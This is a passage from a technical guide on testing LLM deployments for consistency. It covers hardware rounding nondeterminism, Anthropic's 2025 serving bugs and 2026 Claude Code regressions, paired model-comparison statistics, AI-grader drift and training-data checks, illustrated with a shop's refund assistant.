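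Individual answers can still change when the average score is steady, however. In BF16, more than 90% of that model's MATH500 solutions diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Many of the diverging solutions must still have reached the same final answer, or the scores would have moved more. A shop cares about the ones that didn't, because each customer gets a single answer.

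In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, changing the GPU configuration changed 0.63% of individual answers. Accuracy stayed at 73.48% because the right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes cancelled out. If a refund system behaved like that over 10,000 claims, roughly 60 customers would get a different decision, but the shop's monthly report would show no change.

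Work from 2026 extends these results to newer hardware. Cooper and colleagues compared three Nvidia GPUs of different designs, the A100, L40S and H100, on three models and four tests. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend-910 by running each prompt 50 times alongside varying sets of other prompts. Token probabilities fluctuated from run to run by about the same amount on all four chips. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those in the middle changed most. The study compared each chip only with itself, so it doesn't show whether a model gives the same answers on a Huawei chip as on an Nvidia one.

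Of the two groups that varied batch size, Fu and colleagues saw fluctuations grow with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw them shrink. Their set-ups differ, including in the number of GPUs (one against two or four), so both may be right, but it isn't safe to assume that a server is more consistent when it is less busy. All the models in these experiments were small, with at most about 14 billion parameters. A large hosted model could have fewer near-ties, or it could meet more of them because it reasons for longer.

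### Anthropic's three faults

Two chips can round differently without either answer being wrong, but moving to new hardware or software can also introduce bugs. Anthropic had three such bugs at once in August and September 2025.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing started to send some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests over servers, accidentally raised the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a follow-up message usually went to the same server, so a few users got one poor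 answer after another while most noticed nothing.

Starting on 25 August, a configuration error on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

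The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit precision (BF16), but the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions, had moved some steps to 32-bit precision (FP32) for speed. Steps at different precision could rank different tokens highest, which could cause the software to drop the top one. Engineers added a workaround.

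In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code to fix the precision problem properly and removed the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate "top-k" operation, which is allowed to make mistakes among unlikely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed also depended on unrelated operations before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It also undid the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the bug, and on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug on that model.

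Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these precautions weren't enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final answer can miss it. The evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made them look like random decline.

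A rare routing fault barely changes average accuracy. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a misrouted request has a 60% chance of a correct answer instead of 90%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.24 percentage points, which is too little to detect with a 1,000-question test whose standard error is about 0.95 points. If 16% are misrouted, accuracy falls by 4.8 points, which is easy to detect, but only if the test requests pass through the same routing as customers' requests. A test run directly on a healthy server would miss the fault at any percentage.

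Anthropic has since built evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also replaced the approximate top-k operation with an exact one and moved some other steps to FP32, accepting a slight loss of efficiency. The exact operation had once been too slow, and the engineers learned only during the investigation that it no longer was.

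### The same model from different hosts

According to Anthropic, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on its own service in the worst hour, but peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The two TPU faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Some customers could therefore have had real problems with Sonnet 4 that month while others had none.

In this case one company wrote the software and held every platform to the same standard. With an open-weight model, any hosting firm can download the files and choose its own chips, number format and serving software. It can round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, and it may cut long conversations or lay out tool calls differently, all while listing the model under the same name. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work on detecting such substitutions by comparing outputs. Rounding noise makes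 this harder because an honest host's answers will also differ a little from the developer's. A shop that reaches an open-weight model through a gateway should therefore record the host as well as the model, and test each host separately.

### Chips that compute wrongly

All chips round numbers, but a few are defective and give wrong results. When a hardware fault does this without an error signal, it is called *silent data corruption*. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) collects figures that large developers have published. Such faults caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3, and Google reported one every week or two while it trained Gemini.

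*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) measured how often defective AI chips produce wrong outputs by adding fine-grained checks to thousands of training jobs on chips already known to be defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or one in about 1,090 hours (45 days of continuous use). A large training run uses many chips, and if ten of them were defective (a number chosen for illustration), the run would get a wrong result every four or five days. A data team that trains a classifier for ten hours a week on one defective chip would get an error about once in two years, and would be very unlikely to trace it to the chip.

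In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately corrupted matrix multiplications while training small models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults looked like ordinary rounding noise. Others caused brief jumps in the training error, filled the calculation with invalid values, or left lasting errors in the model's parameters. Their remedy is to recompute the latest training step whenever a suspicious update is detected. A corrupted training run for the fraud classifier would still produce a valid file, and checking its checksum would never reveal the damage.

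Testing chips in advance misses many defective ones. Zheng, Wang and colleagues, in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's production cluster and found that the usual synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective devices. Replaying the exact job and data that preceded a failure works better, presumably because some faults appear only under particular workloads. Meta (2025) takes machines out of service for dedicated tests, which cover the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and runs much shorter tests alongside normal work, which cover it in days. It also analyses crashes for signs that a single processor core caused them, and reports that this analysis outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

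Most of this evidence comes from training, where an error can persist in the weights. When a chip is used only to answer customers' requests, a wrong calculation spoils one reply, or several in a row if a conversation stays on the same server. Someone renting chips can't inspect the provider's fleet but can ask which tests the provider runs and how often. They can also rerun a calculation on another machine if the result looks odd.

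### What repeatable answers cost

The most direct way to reduce rounding differences is to compute in FP32, which takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each block to FP32 just before use, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of MATH500 solutions diverged between configurations. Engineers who request FP32 should also check that the chip uses it, because recent Nvidia GPUs usually carry out FP32 matrix multiplication in a shorter format called TF32, which rounds the inputs to ten binary digits after the point, unless someone turns it off.

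Using more digits makes flips rarer but can't rule them out, because cutting the noise tenfold cuts flips only tenfold. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, up to 0.51% of problems still produced different text on different GPUs with LayerCast. Their own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of every addition in the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Those layers' results then matched to the last bit on all three GPUs. Only one problem in the full set of tests still diverged, because of a near-tie in a part of the model that ReproFuse doesn't control, and its final answer was unchanged.

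ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But to keep the arithmetic identical, it avoids tensor cores, the specialised multiplication units that provide much of a modern GPU's speed. Most layers ran faster on the L40S than on the H100, even though the H100 has more than twice the memory bandwidth. Anyone who buys H100s for speed would therefore lose their main advantage by using ReproFuse.

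Thinking Machines addressed variation on a single type of chip. Its *batch-invariant* kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so a customer's answer no longer depends on who else is using the server, but they don't make the answers from an A100 match those from an H100. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that repeated identical requests all produced the same answer with the new kernels, but that a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS then built on the kernels in SGLang, a widely available serving package, as described in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

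Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that such kernels slow down every request on the server, including those that don't need repeatable answers. Their alternative generates text with the ordinary fast kernels, periodically checks it against a fixed calculation, and corrects any token that differs. Only requests that need repeatable output require the extra computation. That would suit a shop that wants to replay disputed refunds for an auditor but doesn't mind if product descriptions vary.

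None of these methods makes a decision better. A repeatable server that wrongly refuses the claim for the cracked kettle will refuse it every time, and writing "broken" instead of "cracked" may still change the answer when the decision is nearly tied. A customer of a hosted model also can't install special kernels. If the supplier returns token probabilities, a cheaper option is to have the model output "pay" or "refuse" as a single token and send the claim to a clerk when their probabilities are close. This doesn't catch a near-tie earlier in the reasoning, so for large refunds the harness could also ask the model twice and send the claim to a clerk if the answers differ.

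### Testing a new chip or server

Whoever runs the model can test a new server before customers use it. A shop that buys from a host can run most of the same checks on a new host before switching.

The engineer first confirms that both servers receive exactly the same input tokens. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, the inputs differed because some runs went past midnight. The template for Llama 3.2, which wraps each conversation in the format the model expects, writes the current date into the prompt, so runs on different days used different prompts. In some comparisons between GPUs, up to 37.6% of problems appeared to diverge, but none did once the researchers fixed the date. Anyone who had tested the old chip on Monday and the new one on Tuesday would have wrongly blamed the chip. The engineer fixes the date only for the test, because the refund assistant needs the real date in daily use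 to apply the policy's deadlines.

The engineer next compares token probabilities, which show small differences before they change any text. The engineer takes a few hundred fixed prompts with stored replies, feeds the same reply to both servers and records the probability that each server gives to every token. If the servers wrote their own replies, the text would soon differ and the probabilities would no longer be comparable. The engineer also compares the old server with itself at several batch sizes to measure normal variation. If the new server differs from the old one by several times that amount, it probably has a wrong setting, such as coarser rounding of the weights or a mistake in the template. A difference of around 0.06 in the margin would be unremarkable for a small BF16 model on a new type of GPU.

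Even when the probabilities match, the software can still make errors when it chooses a token from them, as happened with Anthropic's approximate top-k bug. So the engineer then runs complete refund cases on both servers and compares the decisions case by case as well as the overall scores, using the same statistics as for comparing two versions of a model.

Finding rare faults requires many outputs, but the checks can be simple. A program can look for characters from an unexpected script, payment calls without an order number, refunds larger than the purchase and replies that stop mid-sentence. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one output in 1,000, the engineer needs about 3,000 outputs. At Anthropic's initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, about 370 requests would have given the same chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, though the engineer might not have recognised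 the answer as bad. The test requests should pass through the real routing, with debugging tools off, and include short and long conversations under both light and heavy load.

When the data team rents a different chip, the fraud classifier needs further checks. The team first scores the same old claims with last week's classifier on both chips. It looks closely at claims near the cut-off of 0.8, where a small numerical difference could turn a payment into a refusal. Then it trains a new classifier on each chip, using the same data. These two classifiers won't be identical, because rounding differences build up during training. To see how much two sound classifiers normally disagree, the team also trains twice on the old chip with different random seeds. If the classifier from the new chip disagrees with the others far more than they disagree with each other, the team can repeat the run on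 a second machine of the same type. If the problem disappears, the first machine's chip is probably defective. Otherwise, the cause is probably the software or the chip design.

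## Testing a new model or prompt before it replaces the old one

When a supplier announces a successor to the shop's pinned model, or an engineer wants to reword the assistant's instructions, the old version stays in use until someone switches. Before then, the shop can run both versions on the same refund requests to see which customers would get a different decision.

### Collecting cases from real use

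The engineer builds the test from stored requests, because invented ones tend to be tidier than what customers write. Each case contains everything the model saw at the time: the customer's message, the order, the policy passages and the text of the tracking page. Most of the missing parcels will have arrived since then, so a new model that read today's tracking page would be judging different facts from the old one. A clerk who knows the policy writes down the right decision and amount for each case. During the test, a dummy payment tool records each call without moving any money.

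A random sample shows how often each kind of request occurs, but it contains few of the rare and costly ones. The engineer therefore adds a second group of large refunds, suspected fraud and conversations that once went wrong, and reports its results separately so that they don't distort the overall accuracy. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe a similar set at Tursio, which sells a search tool for business databases. They drew 110 questions from hundreds of production workloads, sorted them into three levels of difficulty and deliberately included some that had failed before.

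Test cases go out of date. If the legal department shortens the returns period from 30 days to 14, a model that correctly refuses a claim may be marked wrong because the stored answer is still "pay". A set collected in October also won't include January's gift claims. The engineer can store the date of the policy with each case, ask a clerk to re-mark the affected cases when a rule changes, and add a fresh sample of claims every month.

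### Counting gains and losses separately

Suppose the shop runs both models on 1,000 requests. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 915, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 55 | 45 |

The new model corrects 55 of the old model's errors but gets 40 cases wrong that the old model got right. These 40 cases are called *negative flips*, and the negative flip rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. (Some papers divide by the 900 cases that the old model got right, which gives 4.4%.) Someone who saw only the 1.5-point gain in accuracy would not know that one customer in 25 would go from a right decision to a wrong one.

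Negative flips, where a new model gets wrong what the old one got right, occur even between models that were not meant to differ. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2% of all images and no gain in accuracy.

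*McNemar's test* checks whether the gain could be luck. It ignores the 905 cases where both models were right or both were wrong. If the two models were equally good, each of the other 95 cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(55 − 40)² / (55 + 40) = 15² / 95 ≈ 2.4,

which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.12. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight, so even the gain is unproven. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from −0.4 to +3.4 points.

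### Sorting the losses by harm

The engineer then reads all 40 broken cases. Suppose that in 28 of them the new model refuses or underpays an honest customer, and in the other 12 it pays a refund that the shop doesn't owe. The honest customers will probably complain, and a clerk can correct the mistakes. Nobody complains about a refund they shouldn't have received, so wrong payments can continue for months.

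Engineers need to sort the 55 fixes the same way. Suppose three of them are wrong payments that only the old model made, so the new model adds 12 wrong payments and removes three. For small counts like these, engineers use the exact version of McNemar's test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it when fewer than 25 cases change. A split of 12 to 3 gives a *p*-value of 0.035, so the evidence that the new model makes more wrong payments is stronger than the evidence that it is better overall.

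At 3,000 requests a month, a net nine wrong payments per thousand means 27 a month, or about $1,600 if the average refund is $60. The real cost could be higher, because fraudsters who find a claim that works will repeat it. The engineer should choose the harm categories before seeing the results, because with ten unrelated categories and no real change in any, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will have a *p*-value below 0.05.

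Reading the cases may also suggest a fix. If nine of the 12 wrong payments went to customers whose parcels were still in transit, a rule in the harness could block payment until the carrier confirms a loss. Such a rule would be more dependable than a prompt asking the model to be careful.

### How many cases the test needs

If each version is tested on its own separate sample, the number of cases needed per version is

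*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*). To detect a fall from 90% to 87%, the shop needs

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770 cases per version.

Running both versions on the same cases usually takes far fewer, because a hard case is hard for both and most of its effect cancels out. The formula becomes

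*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *d* is the share of cases that exactly one version gets right. If *d* is 9.5%, as in the example above, 820 cases are enough to detect the same three-point fall. If *d* is 5%, 430 will do. To confirm a gain as small as 1.5 points, however, the shop would need about 3,300 cases even with pairing.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared paired and separate samples on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15. The paper also examines five common formulas and software tools for calculating sample sizes. Three of them give about half the right number when someone applies the standard correction for pairing to their result for separate samples.

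Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. Fifty complaints about one batch of cracked kettles tell the engineer less than fifty unrelated complaints.

Randomness in a model's output can also cause negative flips. If the old and new models each have a 90% chance of getting a certain case right, a single run of each has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of showing the old model right and the new one wrong. If the engineer runs each model three times and takes the majority result, that chance falls to 2.7%. Comparing the old model with itself shows how many flips to expect from randomness alone.

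In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small open-weight models the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 overall, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology. A single run per question at a temperature of zero missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it showed were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would have been reliable enough.

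Rerunning only the cases that flipped requires fewer runs, but it can't find real changes that the first run missed. Repeated runs also don't replace new cases. If 1,000 requests are each run three times, all the formulas above should still count them as 1,000 requests, not 3,000.

### Adjusting the prompt and repeating on unseen cases

A new model sometimes does worse because the prompt suited the old one better. When Tursio moved away from GPT-4-32k, its old prompts passed 98% of its tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, down from 100% on the old model. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. For instance, it no longer sorted results by date when someone asked how a figure had changed "over time". Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts with explicit formatting rules and more examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. But they had tailored the new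 prompts to those particular failures, so the 100% is weak evidence of how well the prompts would work on other questions.

Choosing among many prompts also inflates the winner's score. Suppose an engineer tries 20 prompts that are all equally good, and chance independently shifts each measured score by about one point (one standard deviation). On average, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than it really is, which is more than the gain in the refund example. The engineer should therefore set aside some cases at the start, adjust the prompt using only the rest, and test the final version on the cases set aside. If it fails and the engineer edits it again, the next final test should use new cases.

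A gain may not carry over to a different kind of question either. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a maker of customer-service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. For one candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the team let an automatic tool rewrite the prompt. The best rewritten prompt raised correctness by about 8 points on Verint's own 51-question test set but lowered it by about half a point on HotpotQA, a public set. The tool had tuned the prompt on HotpotQA questions, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that the model answered "I don't know" more often, to 7.5% of Verint's questions instead of 2.1%. The team found no rewritten prompt clearly better than the original, so it makes sense to try the old prompt first.

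### Deciding, and GitLab's migration process

The engineer should write down the decision rule before seeing the results, since afterwards they could make almost any result look acceptable. If the supplier is about to retire the old model, the shop needs only good evidence that the new one isn't much worse, not proof that it's better. The rule might say that the 95% interval for the change in overall accuracy must stay above −1 point and that wrong payments must not clearly increase. In the refund example, the new model meets the first condition but fails the second. The shop could add the harness rule about parcels in transit and test again, try another model, or have clerks handle those claims.

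Teams rarely choose a model on accuracy alone. Verint began with 11 candidate models that met its privacy, licensing and cost limits. Two couldn't reliably produce the required output format, three showed no clear improvement in correctness, and one was too slow. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most correct answers, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region Verint served. The company chose Qwen3-32B as its main model and Nova 2 Lite for requests that included files.

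GitLab, which makes software for developing and releasing code, publishes its full procedure for switching to a new model, the *Model Migration Process*. A central team adds the new model to a shared gateway and checks that it works with the company's systems. The team responsible for each feature then adjusts its prompts, runs the evaluations and puts the new model behind a *feature flag*, a switch that can turn it on for a small share of users and off again if something goes wrong. When the change is stable, the team removes the flag and updates the documentation.

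GitLab allows one to two weeks for a new version from the same supplier, and one to two months for a new supplier or an upgrade with breaking changes. It aims to finish two to four weeks before the old model is retired. At the upper end, this adds up to about three months, longer than the 60 days' notice Anthropic gives. GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan* also requires 30 days' notice before the company brings in a new AI supplier.

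The migration page, as of 4 December 2026, sets no pass mark or minimum number of cases, so each feature team has to choose its own. Its main example is still the move from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7, which suggests that the time estimates also come from older migrations. The division of work doesn't depend on the model, and a small shop could copy it by having one person check that the new model connects properly and another judge its refund decisions.

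### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

A change to the harness needs the same test as a new model. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes outside the model. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

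| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits that ran out early |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

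Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Its own tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster, and the company decided that users would accept the trade. A summary on the software news site InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, says that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems. For this change, though, the tests did show the loss in capability, and Anthropic was wrong about whether users would accept it.

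The second change was meant to make resuming a session cheaper after a break of more than an hour. The harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it clear the reasoning at every later turn too. The model then continued without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A refund test that contains only new conversations would miss a bug like this, so the shop's test cases should include customers who come back the next day with a photo of the kettle.

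The third change was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called *ablation*. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points, it matches the drop in the sample-size example, which would take about 820 paired cases to detect reliably.

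The changes affected different users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline, as the infrastructure faults of 2025 had. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong, and that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. According to InfoQ, one commenter objected to unannounced changes to the system prompt when the published benchmarks had used an older one.

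Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It applies instructions written for one model only to that model. More of its staff will use the exact version the public gets. Any change that might reduce capability will go through a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual rollout.

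The shop should therefore run the paired test even for a one-line edit to the assistant's instructions. The test has to use the same harness version and settings that customers get, including the reasoning effort, which the shop should list in its record of parts.

### When the AI grader changes

A program can check whether the assistant paid the right amount. Judging whether it explained a refusal clearly requires a person or a second model, called an *AI grader* or judge. The engineer has to measure how often the grader is wrong before relying on its marks. At Verint, three people marked a sample of answers by hand. On the company's own questions, the best grader accepted 90.5% of the correct answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones.

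A grader like that makes real differences look smaller. If true accuracy fell from 90% to 87%, the share of answers it accepted would fall only from 85.2% to 83.6%. Detecting that drop with separate samples would take about 8,200 cases per version, compared with 1,770 if the grader made no errors. Casey and colleagues used a statistical method that corrects for the grader's errors and widens the confidence interval to account for how few answers people had marked. The 37.5% estimate is also very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 19% to 58%.

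Changing the grader's model can undo this calibration. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive models with the same instructions for judging how well a passage answered a search query. Switching from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash changed 2.3% of judgments from right to wrong, while switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini changed 28.0%. (The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct judgments, but accuracy fell by 20 to 22 points, so it must be a share of all judgments.) With different instructions, the same switch to GPT-5 Mini made the grader slightly more accurate, so a grader's reliability depends on the combination of model and prompt.

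Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Qwen 3.6 graded machine-learning research proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5, although many people expect newer graders to be stricter. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. Its average score alone would have made it look more generous, and would have hidden that its scores barely distinguished good proposals from bad any more. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that only one of the adjacent upgrades they compared, from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a 4-billion one, gave a robust gain.

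Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before a new grader marks anything important. A team could have the old and new graders mark the same replies. If the new grader gives nearly every reply the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If the two graders' rankings differ by more than one grader's do when it marks the replies twice, the team has to re-mark its old results with the new grader. If all the scores have just shifted up or down together, it can adjust the pass mark. The researchers set their exact thresholds after seeing some of the data, though the check then gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

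A grader can become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for a fixed grader that agrees less and less with people as users, policies or cases change. If the shop starts allowing store credit for scratched goods, a grader with the old instructions will mark those offers as mistakes.

When scores fall, the team needs to know whether the assistant or the grader is responsible. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method in which the current grader regularly re-scores a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. Because the answers and human marks stay the same, any change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human marks, beyond random variation, must come from the grader. In a trial that replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method identified the cause correctly in all 60 runs. When the shop compares two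 versions of the assistant, it should also use the same grader for both, even if this means re-marking stored answers from the old version.

### Training a new model to keep old answers right

Whoever trains a model can try to prevent negative flips before customers meet them. Ordinary *distillation* trains a new model to imitate an old one's outputs, including its mistakes. Yan and colleagues proposed *focal distillation*, which gives more weight to the examples that the old model got right. For each training example it adds a penalty of

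[*α* + *β* × *c*] × (distance between the two models' outputs),

where *c* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* and *β* set the strength of the effect. When the researchers retrained one image classifier with the same design, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to about 2.4%, while the error rate rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Averaging the outputs of many models cut it further, to 1.70%, but needed about 15 times as many parameters.

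In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple extended the idea to language models. They trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, on top of the new model. Training pulled the adapter towards the new model's output where the adapter predicted the right token, and towards the old model's output elsewhere. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They also argue that replacing one wrong answer with another is a drawback, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

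Later research covers more specific updates. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image classifiers that have to learn new categories, which can shrink the margin by which the right answer outscores the others in the old categories. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) trains a model to decline questions it can't answer, and sets the threshold for declining according to how many correct answers would be lost. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips when someone replaces the search component that selects documents for a model. The refund assistant uses such a component to find policy passages, so an upgrade to that component needs a paired test too.

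A company that uses a supplier's hosted model can't retrain it, but it could keep both versions and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026) tried this with 10% of requests in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because going back to the old model also loses answers that the new one gets right. No single warning sign worked for every task and update, and most of the signs they tested require access to the model's internal calculations, which suppliers of hosted models rarely give. This approach also stops working when the supplier retires the old version.

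The data team, however, trains the fraud classifier itself and keeps last week's version, so it could use focal distillation in the weekly run. That helps only while the answers the old classifier got right are still correct. If fraudsters have started to imitate claims that the old classifier correctly approved, the team needs the new one to classify such claims differently.

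## Accepting new training and reference data

The refund assistant's fraud classifier is trained each week on recent claims, and its hosted model reads the nightly copy of the refund policy. A mistake in the policy reaches customers the next morning and stops once someone corrects the document and copies it again. A mistake in the training data does no harm until a classifier trained on it goes into use, but correcting the data doesn't repair that classifier, so the team has to train another one.

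| What arrives | Effect on refunds | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The account-age field has a new name | The classifier sees a blank for every customer | Schema |
| Prices are in cents instead of dollars | A $60 kettle looks like a $6,000 purchase | Range |
| One warehouse's claims are missing | The new classifier learns nothing recent about its customers | Completeness |
| The nightly copy failed | The assistant applies an old policy | Freshness |
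| Recent frauds that nobody has discovered yet | The classifier learns to treat them as honest | Age of the labels |
| A new 14-day returns rule, with the old 30-day page still in the folder | The answer depends on which page the search finds | Test questions |

### Checks before training

The checks that take the least work come first, partly because a failure there makes the later ones misleading. If prices arrive in cents instead of dollars, for example, a statistical comparison will make it look as if the shop's customers are spending far more than before.

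A *schema* check confirms that every expected field is present, correctly named and holds the right kind of value. A range check then flags impossible values, such as a negative price. The range check can still miss a change of unit, because a $9 mug priced in cents arrives as "900", which is a believable price in dollars. The team therefore also compares the median price with last week's. *Ascent* (2026) describes a system, used by 36 people between July and September 2026, that lets AI agents analyse clinical databases. It reports that the mistakes that mattered occurred in analyses that ran without errors and returned plausible numbers. Unexpected zeros and near-perfect matches often meant that the agent had used the wrong table or unit.

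To check completeness, the team counts rows and blanks separately for each warehouse, carrier and country. If a warehouse that handles 5% of claims drops out of the data, the total falls by only 5%, which could be an ordinary quiet week. To check freshness, the team looks at the date of the newest record in the file, because the file's own date only shows when the job last ran, and a job can copy the same old records every night.

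The *labels*, the recorded right answers the classifier learns from, need their own date check. According to the Stanford course notes *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), customers typically have one to three months to dispute a card payment, and an undisputed payment can be presumed legitimate only after that period. Refund fraud probably takes about as long to come to light. If the shop trains on the last 26 weeks of claims and waits 13 weeks for fraud to surface, half of its training data is too recent to have settled labels. Leaving those weeks out makes the classifier out of date, while counting every undisputed claim as honest teaches it to accept the newest kinds of fraud. As a compromise, the team can include recent frauds that clerks have confirmed and leave out recent claims that only appear honest. This makes fraud look more common than it is, so the team has to correct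 the proportions.

### Measuring a shift

The *population stability index* (PSI) measures how far one input has moved from its distribution in a reference period. The team sorts the input's values into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*),

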